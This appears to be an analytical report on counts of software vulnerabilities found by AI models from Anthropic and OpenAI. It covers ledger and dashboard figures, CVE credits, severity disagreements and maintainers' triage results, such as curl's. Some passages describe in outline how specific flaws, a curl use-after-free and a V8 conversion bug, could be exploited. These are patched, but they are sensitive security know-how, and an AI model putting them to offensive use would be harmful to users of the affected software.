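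Anthropic reveals each ledger entry in stages. Until Anthropic notifies the maintainer, the entry shows only the hash and the commitment date. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the discovery date, status and severity ratings. It reveals the project and the type of bug only once the disclosure window closes.

### Why VulnCheck counted 217 fixes

The ledger and the dashboard seem to cover the same reports. EconoTimes counted 5,087 ledger entries marked "disclosed", which Coopersmith pointed out in May is Anthropic's term for reported to the maintainer, not made public. The dashboard shows the same number of reports to maintainers. VulnCheck suspected a bug in the ledger's "disclosed" filter because its own breakdown had only 4,866 entries that were disclosed but not fixed. The difference of 221 is almost the same as the number of fixed entries, 217, so the filter probably includes flaws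 that maintainers have since fixed.

If so, the dashboard counts 412 patches that the ledger does not show as fixed. The disclosure window explains part of this gap. Details of a flaw stay sealed for 45 days after its patch, so a patch released on 1 October could count toward the 629 immediately, while the details stayed sealed until mid-November. The pattern suggests that the "fixed" label has to wait as well, though Anthropic doesn't state this. The dashboard's list of CVEs shows a similar lag, with fewer than half of the 230 listed by number on 2 November.

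The waiting period can't explain the whole gap. The dashboard showed 421 patches by 8 September, when Garrity published his earlier analysis. The 45-day wait for those patches ended by 23 October, so Anthropic should normally have revealed all 421 by 2 November. The ledger showed 217 fixes, which leaves about 200 patches that were probably overdue for publication. The policy allows longer waits when a patch is unusually hard to install, but Anthropic has not said how often it used that exception.

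Anthropic acknowledged a related delay in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, published on 16 November 2026. Some high and critical findings had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and the company gave the maintainers another 30 days. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity had already found ten overdue entries in June. At that point the ledger showed 27 fixes and the dashboard showed 97 patches.

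VulnCheck's claim that Anthropic fixed only 15 more flaws between September and November is therefore mistaken. The number of fixes in the ledger rose by 15, but the dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period, and the maintainers released the patches, not Anthropic. VulnCheck also counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, which is another sign that the ledger is incomplete.

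The gap should narrow under Anthropic's new rules. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days before publication if their severity is high or critical, and 45 days for the rest. It will also publish full details 30 days after a patch instead of 45. Reports already in progress will keep their old deadlines, except for overdue ones.

### Duplicates, withdrawals and the November correction

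The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as an entry that Anthropic later finds to describe the same bug as another of its own findings. For instance, a model may separately report two crashes that have the same cause. VulnCheck instead treats the 1,654 duplicates as evidence that other people found and fixed the bugs while Anthropic was waiting to report them.

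The apparent jump from two duplicates in September is also unreliable. EconoTimes notes that the earlier ledger labeled those two entries "merged", so the categories may not be comparable. VulnCheck's article also gives two different counts of duplicates, 1,654 in the text and 1,670 in the table.

The 419 withdrawals are more relevant to VulnCheck's argument, because Anthropic withdraws a finding when it repeats a known issue. But the total also includes findings that Anthropic retracted for other reasons and entries that it replaced after editing the details, so it doesn't show how often outsiders found a flaw first. Garrity had better evidence in September, when he found 18 revealed flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic now agrees that rediscovery is becoming more common, and gives this as a reason for shortening its deadlines. VulnCheck is probably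 right that leaving findings in a queue is dangerous, even though the duplicates don't measure that danger.

In its November update, Anthropic lowered three totals from their October levels: all reports to maintainers, direct reports and acknowledgments. It explained that many reported findings were duplicates of its other findings, and that it had stopped counting these and some withdrawn findings.

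Anthropic did not publish the size of the correction, but it was probably large. On 8 October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who wanted them in bulk. The dashboard counted 3,225 direct reports on 2 November. The difference of up to about 1,800 is close to the number of duplicates and withdrawals that had appeared in the ledger since August. If the correction accounts for most of the difference, around a third of the bulk reports were duplicates or findings that Anthropic later withdrew, and maintainers may have spent time on them before anyone noticed.

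The correction also makes growth since May harder to measure, because Anthropic does not appear to have corrected the May total of 1,596 reports in the same way.

Removing duplicates and withdrawals from the ledger's 7,349 entries leaves 5,276. Poireault (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Garrity had found these "validated as real unique vulnerabilities". The subtraction shows only that Anthropic had not labeled them as duplicates or withdrawn them. Most went to maintainers without independent review. Anthropic's comparison of severity ratings includes 1,868 ledger findings that outside firms had reviewed, equal to about 35% of the 5,276.

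Anthropic's earlier wording may have encouraged this mistake. Anthropic wrote in its *Disclosure ledger* that it published a hash once an outside firm had validated the finding. But the ledger already had 1,611 entries in May, when Anthropic had sent only 467 reports after outside review.

### Claude's severity ratings against other people's

Claude tends to rate flaws as more serious than maintainers do. In September, Garrity compared the ledger entries that had ratings from both. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

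Anthropic attributes the disagreement to project-specific rules that maintainers often apply and that Claude doesn't have when it rates severity. For example, a crash caused by a malicious file matters less in a program that only opens files its owner created. Garrity suspects the model is making a generic judgment and might do better with instructions from an expert in severity scoring. The ledger doesn't include the individual scores that make up a Common Vulnerability Scoring System rating, so outsiders can't see which ones Claude and the maintainers disagree on.

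The comparison also mostly leaves out flaws that maintainers have not yet addressed, or have fixed without an advisory, because maintainers' ratings typically come from published advisories. So the 51.3% figure can't be applied directly to everything Claude has found, but it is a good reason not to treat Claude's count of serious flaws as settled.

Claude looks much better in Anthropic's comparison with the outside firms, whose severity ratings exactly matched Claude's for 88.0% of the 1,868 findings. Claude rated 77% of the findings high or critical, and the firms rated 76% that way. They disagreed more about the 302 findings that Claude rated critical. The firms kept that rating for 170 of them and lowered most of the others to high.

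This agreement is surprisingly strong compared with May, when reviewers agreed with Claude's high or critical rating for only 69% of the candidates they had found to be real. In the November comparison, the firms agreed for 96%. Claude may have improved, but part of the change probably comes from how Anthropic selects findings for the ledger. It enters those it has reported or plans to report, and it prioritizes serious flaws. If Claude rates a flaw critical and a firm rates it low, the flaw is less likely to enter the ledger and be included in the comparison.

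### The projection of 3,900 serious flaws

In May, Anthropic predicted that nearly 3,900 of the candidate flaws its open-source scan had already found would prove to be real and of high or critical severity. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 candidates as high or critical. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as both real and that severe. Applying that rate to all 6,202 gives about 3,870.

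The prediction depends on the 1,752 reviewed candidates being typical of the 4,450 still waiting. Anthropic did not describe them as a random sample, and it had good reason to start with the flaws that could do the most harm or that came with a working exploit. If it did, a smaller share of the remaining candidates would probably be confirmed as serious. If reviewers confirmed 40% of them, the final total would be about 2,900, and at 20% it would be about 2,000. The share could instead be higher if reviewers started with flaws that were easy to reproduce and left complicated but dangerous ones for later.

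Duplicates could reduce the projected 3,900 further. They made up 23% of the ledger in November, and the same share here would leave about 3,000 distinct flaws. That adjustment is probably too large, because the November correction seems to have mainly affected reports that had not gone through outside review.

The November figures make a total in the thousands plausible. Outside firms had rated 1,411 findings in the ledger as high or critical, and Anthropic had thousands of other valid findings that it had not reported after review. But these totals include candidates that Anthropic found after May, perhaps some with other models, so they don't test the original prediction. To test it, Anthropic would have to publish what happened to the 6,202 candidates, or ask the firms to review a random sample of those still in the queue. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share of serious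 flaws to within about five percentage points.

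## How many CVEs are credited to restricted models?

No public source appears to count the CVEs that came from restricted models. The closest figure is VulnCheck's total of 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic by 9 November 2026, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published that year. That total includes flaws found with public Claude models and leaves out many of the flaws Glasswing partners find in their own products. OpenAI has announced much larger totals of findings and fixes, but outsiders can match very few of them to public records.

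### Who writes the credit

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) assigns each CVE. The CNA is typically the maker of the affected product or an outside security research group (Epoch AI, 2026). The finder reports a flaw, and the CNA decides whether to give it a CVE, writes the record and fills in the credit field. Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July, but only for software that it develops, maintains or distributes (Forkast, 2026), so Mozilla still writes the record when Claude finds a flaw in its Firefox browser.

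CNAs have no standard wording for credits. In April VulnCheck collected the credits on 40 CVEs connected with Anthropic, and they varied widely:

| CVE | Software | Credit | Model named |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-2763 | Firefox | Seven people "using Claude from Anthropic" | Claude, no version |
| CVE-2026-4747 | FreeBSD | "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" | Claude, no version |
| CVE-2026-5446 | wolfSSL | "Calif.io in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research" | Claude, no version |
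| CVE-2026-5194 | wolfSSL | "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic" | None |
| CVE-2026-28386 | OpenSSL | Two researchers from the security firm Aisle and one from Anthropic | None |

None of the 40 credits specifies which Claude model found the flaw. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found CVE-2026-5194, the wolfSSL certificate flaw, but the credit lists only a researcher and his employer, so a search of the credit fields for "Mythos" would miss it. The CVE record format has a category for crediting tools, but CNAs don't have to use it.

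A record may also credit nobody. When a company finds a flaw in its own product, it has no outside finder to credit, even if a restricted model did most of the work. If it used several models, it might also struggle to choose one to name. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) quotes a Palo Alto Networks executive who said the company was using Mythos, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber to look for vulnerabilities. Of these, only Mythos and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber were restricted.

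The number of CVEs can also differ from the number of flaws. A flaw in a bank's private software normally gets no CVE, because nobody outside the bank needs to install the fix. Anthropic lets open-source maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory. Mozilla often groups memory-safety bugs that its own developers find under a single CVE, so the 271 Firefox flaws it found with Mythos Preview may be covered by fewer than 271 CVEs.

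Some records may also arrive late. At a July conference on AI, the people who handle reports and assign CVEs said their workload had increased sharply, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026).

### From 40 CVEs in April to 442 in November

VulnCheck published its first count on 15 April. It searched the CVE database for the word "Anthropic" and found 75 records. Of these, 35 described flaws in Anthropic's own tools, such as Claude Code, or in other companies' integrations. The other 40 credited Anthropic or researchers working with it. They covered 28 flaws in Firefox, nine in wolfSSL and one each in NGINX Plus, FreeBSD and OpenSSL.

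VulnCheck could tie only one of the 40 CVEs directly to Project Glasswing. This was CVE-2026-4747, a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had said Mythos Preview found and exploited without human help. That count was soon out of date, because in May Anthropic also credited Mythos Preview with finding the wolfSSL certificate flaw.

Many of the other 38 probably came from public models. CNAs had published 30 of the 40 records before Glasswing began on 7 April, including all 28 for Firefox. Anthropic traces its Firefox work to late 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5, a public model, had nearly solved a test of whether models could reproduce known flaws, so Anthropic's researchers built a harder test from old Firefox CVEs. An early version of Mythos Preview may have contributed to some of the later records, but the credits don't show it.

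Garrity has since widened VulnCheck's search, which now covers CVE records, GitHub advisories, changes to the Linux kernel's code and Anthropic's disclosure ledger. He also reads advisories by hand to catch CVEs that the searches miss. He publishes the list, so anyone can check an entry.

The hand checking is valuable but fallible. VulnCheck's April summary attributes ten of the 40 CVEs to the security firm Calif, but the detailed list shows nine, because the summary includes the wolfSSL flaw credited to Carlini. The tracker also counts a full CVE for Anthropic when Anthropic shares the credit. For example, two of the three people credited for the OpenSSL flaw worked for Aisle. Garrity later described an OpenSSL flaw, possibly the same one, that Aisle had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

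*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the total had reached 126 by late July. VulnCheck therefore added 86 CVEs in the 15 weeks after its first count and another 316 in the next 15 weeks. Its average of 63 a month does not show this acceleration. Part of the increase may come from the wider search, but a delay between discovery and publication would also produce few records at first and many more once the waiting periods ended.

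Garrity wrote in July that only 126 of Anthropic's 23,019 findings had resulted in published CVEs. That comparison mixes two groups. His total may still have included the 28 Firefox CVEs from April, and Anthropic's list shows that at least those did not come from the ledger.

### Why Anthropic counts 230 CVEs and 503 GHSAs

Anthropic counts the identifiers attached to findings in its ledger, while VulnCheck counts any published CVE it can attribute to Anthropic, whether or not the flaw is in the ledger.

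On 2 November the dashboard listed 95 CVEs by number, including only 11 of the 40 in VulnCheck's April count. Those 11 were the nine wolfSSL CVEs, the NGINX CVE and the FreeBSD CVE. The missing 29 were the 28 Firefox CVEs and the shared OpenSSL one. An embargo can't explain their absence, because all of them had been public since April or earlier. Anthropic apparently keeps its early Firefox work separate from the dashboard.

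The same difference in scope may affect the Linux counts. VulnCheck searches the kernel's code changes for credits to Anthropic, and the kernel's developers assign CVEs to a large share of their bug fixes. The dashboard listed only two Linux CVEs. If Anthropic's researchers sent other kernel fixes outside the ledger, VulnCheck would count the resulting CVEs but the dashboard would not.

Anthropic has also failed to record some identifiers. In June, Garrity found that only 14 of the published ledger entries showed a CVE, although every published entry had one. For example, the ledger entry for a flaw in the publishing platform Ghost omitted its number, CVE-2026-26980, which was in the GitHub advisory. The ledger also lacked CVE-2026-4747, the one flaw VulnCheck had tied to Glasswing. Both numbers were on the dashboard by November.

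Anthropic's own lists have been inconsistent. In September, Garrity found 70 CVEs on the separate CVE list and 82 in the main ledger. For GHSAs, the figures were 49 and 77. He suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the data and had not reviewed it enough.

GHSAs probably outnumber CVEs because they are easier to create. On GitHub, a maintainer can open a private draft advisory as soon as a report arrives, and the draft gets a GHSA number immediately, while a CVE requires a further request. Many of the 503 GHSAs may therefore belong to flaws that maintainers are still working on.

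Because the two kinds of identifier overlap, these totals don't show how many flaws have no identifier. On 22 May, Anthropic's first dashboard showed that 88 of the 97 patched flaws had a CVE or a GHSA, so about 9% had neither. The November dashboard gives no equivalent figure.

### OpenAI's totals and the records behind them

OpenAI's largest figures come from Codex Security, a tool that scans code, tests suspected flaws and proposes fixes for a person to review. In April, OpenAI said the tool had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for critical and high-severity vulnerabilities (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). "Contributed to" could mean anything from finding the flaw to suggesting one line of the patch.

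OpenAI gave a far larger total in its June announcement, *Daybreak: Tools for securing every organization in the world*. According to *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* (Mascellino, 2026), Codex Security had scanned over 30 million code changes in 30,000 codebases since March, and more than 500,000 findings had been logged as fixed. The increase from April's 3,000 does not measure growth, because the April figure covered only the two highest severity levels.

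This work is very unlikely to produce 500,000 CVEs, which would be more than five times the number that all CNAs had published in 2026 by early November. Many of the findings must be minor, in private code, or in software that had not yet been released. OpenAI doesn't say how many involved a restricted model, so the total can't be used to measure what verified access produced.

Its announcements about named cyber models are easier to check, though still incomplete:

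| Announced (2026) | OpenAI's claim | Model | What outsiders can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Two flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome | GPT‑5.6‑Cyber | CVE-2026-15903 for one of them |
| August | At least five flaws in a mobile operating system, three in a database and over 400 in an operating system kernel | GPT‑5.6‑Cyber | No product names or identifiers |
| November | 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox | GPT‑6 Cyber | Mozilla confirms the work, but there seems to be no list of CVEs |
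| November | Exploits for a critical flaw in the compression tool Brotli | GPT‑6 Cyber with other OpenAI models | The product is named, but apparently no identifier |

In the clearest case, OpenAI explains that V8 skipped a safety check when it converted certain values to whole numbers. An undefined value could become a very large number, which an attacker could use to read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the flaw and reported it to Google, which fixed it and assigned the CVE. The model also found a second flaw that would let the attacker escape one of V8's internal barriers. OpenAI gives no CVE for that flaw, so a count of CVEs would include only one of the two.

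Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated all 81 flaws as high severity. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, confirmed that GPT‑6 Cyber had found previously unknown high-severity flaws and helped Mozilla ship fixes, but he did not repeat the number 81 in his statement. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that the model also showed that 30 known Firefox problems were more serious than Mozilla had thought. Reassessing known problems may be useful, but it need not produce new CVEs.

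Reports differ on how many of the flaws have a fix. Help Net Security says Mozilla has released fixes for "many" of the 81. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing CyberScoop, says the owners had patched all the flaws OpenAI announced that day, including those in Linux and Brotli. "All" seems too broad, and "many" safer, because Clubic reports that OpenAI had told the Linux maintainers about 304 serious kernel flaws and was still working on fixes for the rest.

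Help Net Security reports that researchers used GPT‑6 Cyber and other models to develop and validate exploits for the Brotli flaw. It doesn't say that GPT‑6 Cyber found the flaw, so the case is limited evidence that the model can discover vulnerabilities.

### Comparing the developers

OpenAI doesn't appear to have a public ledger like Anthropic's, and VulnCheck has not published a matching count of OpenAI's CVEs. Anthropic may therefore look more productive than OpenAI, or less successful, simply because it publishes more data.

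Garrity's July report comes closest to a count across developers. He combined his Anthropic list with one from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which tracks flaws found with AI. Together they contained 1,061 CVEs. Anthropic's 126 would be about 12% of these, but Garrity does not break down the other 935 by developer.

Some of the 935 may still involve Claude. In *The First CVE Wave*, Garrity describes how Naveen Sunkavally found a flaw in the messaging software ActiveMQ. Sunkavally gave Claude a few basic prompts and estimated that Claude did 80% of the work. A tracker could reasonably list the flaw under Sunkavally, Claude or both.

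There seems to be no comparable total for Google's own security agents. Garrity found in the spring that Chrome's CVE disclosures had risen 563% from the previous year. He suspected a combination of Mythos and Google's models but had no confirmation of which tools Google used. OpenAI's V8 report has since added another possible source of Chrome CVEs, so Chrome's total can't be used to measure any single developer's results.

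Other vendors also published many more CVEs. Mozilla's total rose by 157% and Apache's by 170%. GitHub's rose by 476%, but GitHub said no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume. This suggests a broad change in how people look for vulnerabilities, which Glasswing can only partly explain. Public models, more human researchers and more willingness to request CVEs could all have contributed.

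### Is 0.5% a small share?

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it claimed to have found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. Seven months later, VulnCheck could attribute only 442 published CVEs of any severity to the company, and at least 30 of those predated the program. This is good evidence that Glasswing had not yet greatly changed the public record of vulnerabilities, but weaker evidence against the claim that the flaws exist, because most of Anthropic's findings have not reached the stage where they would get a public CVE.

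The percentage also depends on which CVEs are counted. The 93,450 CVEs include flaws in obscure software as well as in operating systems and browsers. For example, specialist companies have greatly increased the number of CVEs for WordPress plugins. Epoch AI limits its analysis of severe CVEs to 21 well-known organizations to avoid noisy reports from less reputable sources. VulnCheck could make a fairer comparison by calculating Anthropic's share of CVEs in widely used software, ideally by severity.

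A 0.5% share of the world's published vulnerabilities is not obviously small for a single finder, and it seems to be rising. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) put the total in the US vulnerability database at 45,207 by 27 July. Anthropic's 126 CVEs would have been about 0.3% of that. The two totals come from different sources, so the increase is approximate.

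Three kinds of missing fixes could make Anthropic's true share larger, some by much more than others. Fixes without an advisory probably matter least. If 9% of the 629 flaws patched by November had no identifier, the same proportion as in May, counting them would add fewer than 60 flaws to the 442 and leave the share close to 0.5%.

Partners' work could matter much more. Most vulnerabilities in their private systems will never get a CVE, and those in their commercial products may get one that doesn't mention Anthropic. The rise in Chrome's CVEs shows that a partner's output can change sharply, but without credits nobody outside Google can tell how much of the rise is due to Mythos.

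Of the 230 CVEs that Anthropic counted in November, 135 were not yet on its public list, and maintainers had yet to patch more than 4,400 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported. If all 5,087 eventually got their own CVEs, they would equal about 5% of the year's total so far. Some will turn out to be false alarms or share a CVE, so the real figure should be lower. But this backlog alone could still increase Anthropic's share severalfold.

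## What do the recipients of the findings report?

Maintainers and public agencies that have checked AI-generated findings mostly agree that the bugs are real, but they accept very different shares of them as vulnerabilities. In November 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, found a real problem in 41 of 45 reports from Anthropic but accepted only five as vulnerabilities. The same month, according to OpenAI, a review by two EU bodies put the share of genuine issues at 95%. That figure may include ordinary bugs, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with curl's results. Recipients also report that checking findings takes time, which counts of findings don't measure.

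### curl's first test, in May

Curl is the best-documented recipient because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes his team's verdicts on the findings. Many programs use curl's code to upload and download data, and Stenberg says it has many billions of installations.

In May, Stenberg received a Mythos Preview scan of 178,000 lines of curl's code (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After curl's team checked them, one low-severity vulnerability remained. Security Affairs' *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw* quotes his conclusion that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools.

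SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that others in the industry attributed the result more to the state of curl's code than to Mythos's ability. The curl developers and outside auditors have searched that code for years, partly by fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail). A model that finds few vulnerabilities in such code might still find many in other software.

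Stenberg also never used the model himself. Someone else ran the scan for him, and the blogger Sethi objects in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that nobody knows what method that person used or how well they knew curl. Sethi would bet that Stenberg would have got very different results himself. That is a guess, but one scan by an unknown method is a weak test of what the model can do when an expert uses it. One in five is also an unreliable accuracy rate, since one more accepted finding would have doubled it.

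### OSS Scanner sends 45 reports

The curl project requested the second test, which was larger. OSS Scanner, the free service that Anthropic launched in October, is modeled on OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects. A maintainer enrolls a project by submitting a short file to the scanner's public code repository. Anthropic then periodically scans the project on its own machines and emails the findings to the maintainers.

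The findings arrive without human review, so the maintainers triage them. Findings no longer wait in Anthropic's long review queue, and the people who know the code best judge them. But this also moves the work from a large company to people who are often volunteers.

curl joined at the end of October, and the first email arrived on 5 November, as Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, recounts. It contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities, of which Anthropic's analysis rated one medium and 44 low. Each came with a written report and code to reproduce the problem, and several had a suggested patch. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which curl's team had not yet analyzed when Stenberg wrote.

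The team accepted five of the 45 reports (11.1%) as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

An earlier tally looked better for Anthropic. After 34 reports, the curl team had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and rejected 19, according to Poireault. Nine were still undecided, so the team had confirmed 24% of the 25 it had decided. The final total was five, which means the team changed its mind about at least one of the six. Partial tallies can mislead, especially when a project is still working out what counts as a vulnerability.

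Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. The confirmed share was below the average for the reports curl had received in 2026. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the batch, against about 43% of reports earlier in the year. Part of the difference is because curl has been raising its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability. To tell how much, the team would need to judge other people's reports from the same weeks by the same standard.

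The 36 ordinary bugs still had some value, because curl's developers want to fix them. But Stenberg notes that AI tools tend to find problems that no user has run into. If the findings stay this trivial, he thinks curl could reasonably reconsider taking part.

### The serious flaw outside the batch

The 45 reports do not include CVE-2026-92392, the most important vulnerability OSS Scanner is known to have found in curl. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with the scanner before curl enrolled. Stenberg calls it one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time, and his team rated its severity high.

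The attack begins when someone uses curl to upload data to a malicious server. The server interrupts the upload in a way that makes curl discard its record of the transfer but keep a pointer to the memory where the record was. While shutting down, curl downloads more data from the server into that memory and treats it as the old record. Part of the record determines which code curl runs next, so the server can now control what curl runs.

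The attack would be very hard to carry out. The upload has to be about 135 kilobytes, the attack depends on a memory layout that varies between systems, and there is room for only about 23 bytes of attack code. Stenberg expects that most attempts would just crash the program, which is why curl did not rate the flaw critical.

Even so, curl released version 8.23.0 a few weeks early, on 14 October. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) attributes the early release to one report of a "rather significant flaw", almost certainly this one. The release also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

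Adding this report to the November batch would raise the accepted share only from 11% to 13%, but the flaw it describes probably matters more than the other five combined. The accepted share counts every report equally, so it is a poor measure of how much danger a scan has removed.

The flaw also weakens the case that AI scanning has little to offer well-tested code. If the faulty code was already in curl in May, the Mythos Preview scan missed it. The later discovery could be due to a better model, a better method or more computing time. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic officially says which model OSS Scanner uses, so the serious flaw and the 45 reports aren't clear evidence about restricted models.

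### What public agencies found

Public agencies have published more favorable results. The EU gained access to OpenAI's security tools in July after months of negotiation, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*. By September, its cybersecurity agency ENISA and CERT-EU, which responds to attacks on EU institutions, had confirmed four flaws found with an OpenAI model.

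The worst of the four flaws was CVE-2026-73431 in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking vulnerabilities. When a user asked to recover an account, the program sent a link but never checked whether someone had already used it. An attacker who obtained an old link could reset the password and take over the account. The flaw's severity score in the public record is 8.8 out of 10. All four now have fixes.

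In November, ENISA and CERT-EU published a joint report on a larger review, which covered 27 software projects. OpenAI summarizes the report on its website. The agencies used several frontier models, including OpenAI models they accessed through Daybreak, and tools such as Codex Security. Software maintainers assessed 88 of the potential issues the review found and confirmed 95% of them, or about 84, as genuine.

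This is some of the best evidence in favor of the models, because the maintainers made the judgments and neither developer chose the projects, as far as OpenAI's account shows. But OpenAI doesn't say how many issues the models raised in total, so the 88 that were assessed could be nearly all of them or a small share. If they were a small share, the maintainers may have started with the most convincing issues. OpenAI also gives no breakdown by severity.

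The 95% covers all the models in the review, so it can't be attributed to OpenAI's models alone either. MLex reports that ENISA received GPT‑5.6‑Cyber before GPT‑6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither the European Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing. The configuration matters because a version with more safeguards may refuse work that another would complete.

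CERT Polska's work covers more of the steps between finding a flaw and protecting users, though on a much smaller scale. On 5 September, it published six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's routers. Its researchers directed the OpenAI models and tested each suspected flaw on real systems. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska checked that they stopped what OpenAI calls "the attacks it had observed". This could mean attacks by criminals or spies, in which case the fixes closed holes that someone was already using, or attacks that the researchers carried out in their own tests, which would be much weaker evidence of protection.

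Muncaster (2026) reported in June, in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, that British departments had also used frontier models to find more than 400 vulnerabilities in their own systems. An owner that scans its own systems can fix a problem without waiting for an outside maintainer. But the total can't be compared with curl's 11% or ENISA's 95% without the number of findings the departments rejected.

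### Why the confirmed shares differ so much

OpenSSL is a cryptography library similar to wolfSSL. Monthly vulnerability reports to the OpenSSL Foundation rose from nine to 70, according to ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovery Outpaces Remediation Efforts* (2026), a summary of press coverage. The foundation received more than 400 reports in a year and published 43 CVEs.

| Recipient | Reports | Real or "genuine" | Accepted as vulnerabilities |
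|---|---|---|---|
| curl, OSS Scanner batch | 45 | 41 (91%) | 5 (11%) |
| Maintainers in the ENISA and CERT-EU review | 88 assessed | About 84 (95%) | No figure from OpenAI |
| OpenSSL, reports from all sources | Over 400 | No figure | 43 CVEs (at most 11%) |

Most of the apparent conflict between curl and ENISA disappears if both use the broader measure. The difference between 91% and 95% could easily be chance in samples this small. Anthropic's 94.2% true positive rate, which comes from outside firms, is also closer to a count of real bugs than of flaws that maintainers would call vulnerabilities. The OpenSSL percentage is the roughest of the three because several reports may describe the same flaw and some may still lead to CVEs.

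A bug is a vulnerability only if an attacker can use it to do harm, and judging that requires knowing how people use the software. Stenberg describes models that invent strange combinations of curl's options until something unexpected happens. The result may be a genuine bug, but if no real program would use that combination, fixing it protects nobody. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, his slides for an October talk, Stenberg (2026) calls AI great at finding bugs and "still weak at understanding security context".

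OpenSSL has the same problem with severity. Arab48's *اكتشاف الثغرات أسرع من إصلاحها* (2026), which draws on an Axios report, explains that OpenSSL's security team judges severity by considering the affected versions, the settings and how people run the software. A flaw that exposes a server's private keys is far more serious than one that appears only with rare settings. In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, lists "over-inflated severity scores" among the limitations of AI tools. Stenberg points out that human reporters also exaggerate severity.

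The choice of software also affects the results. Years of testing have removed many of curl's easier flaws, so a new search is more likely to find obscure ones. A reusable password link, like the one in Vulnerability-Lookup, is a much simpler mistake. The maintainers of a young or neglected project may confirm a larger share of the same model's reports. That share could instead be smaller if poor documentation leads the model to report intended behavior as a flaw. Nobody seems to have tested this by running the same model in the same way on matched groups of well-tested and neglected projects.

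The two sets of findings also differed in severity. The model rated all 97 findings from an early version of OSS Scanner high or critical, but rated 44 of curl's 45 low. Professional testers checked the 97 against Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, and 88% met them, while curl's team used its own criteria. The drop from 88% to 11% therefore can't show that the scanner got worse.

Some senders filter findings heavily before reporting them to maintainers. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot called Codename MDASH, in which GitHub and Microsoft checked thousands of AI findings and privately sent only 99 reports to six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than about 5% of the raw findings became reports. The six projects received about 16 reports each on average, while curl got 45 unfiltered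 ones in a single email. Maintainers would probably accept a large share of such filtered reports, but much of the credit would belong to the people who filtered them.

Finally, organizations are more likely to publish their successes than their failures. CERT Polska's six flaws are all real, but it published them only after testing, and OpenAI's account does not include a count of the suspected flaws that failed. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* notes that FreeBSD's developers issued a security advisory, FreeBSD-SA-26:08, for the flaw that Mythos Preview found and exploited. The advisory confirms that finding, and Mozilla's statement confirms the Firefox flaws, but neither includes the number of wrong reports that came with the correct ones. curl's figures are especially useful because Stenberg published a verdict on every report in the batch.

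### The work of checking

In his October slides, Stenberg estimated that each report takes "hours to days" to assess. Assessing all 45 would take one person more than four working weeks at four hours each, or nine weeks at eight hours each. That is 36 to 72 hours for each of the five accepted vulnerabilities, although the same work also turned up 36 ordinary bugs.

Better reports can take longer to assess, because a plausible report needs a proper investigation even if it turns out to be wrong. In early 2026, curl's main trouble was reports that described functions and crashes that did not exist, and a maintainer could dismiss many of these fairly quickly. curl stopped paying for bug reports, and by April Stenberg was saying that such "slop" was no longer a problem, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). The number of reports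 rose, and the share that curl confirmed rose above its 2024 level.

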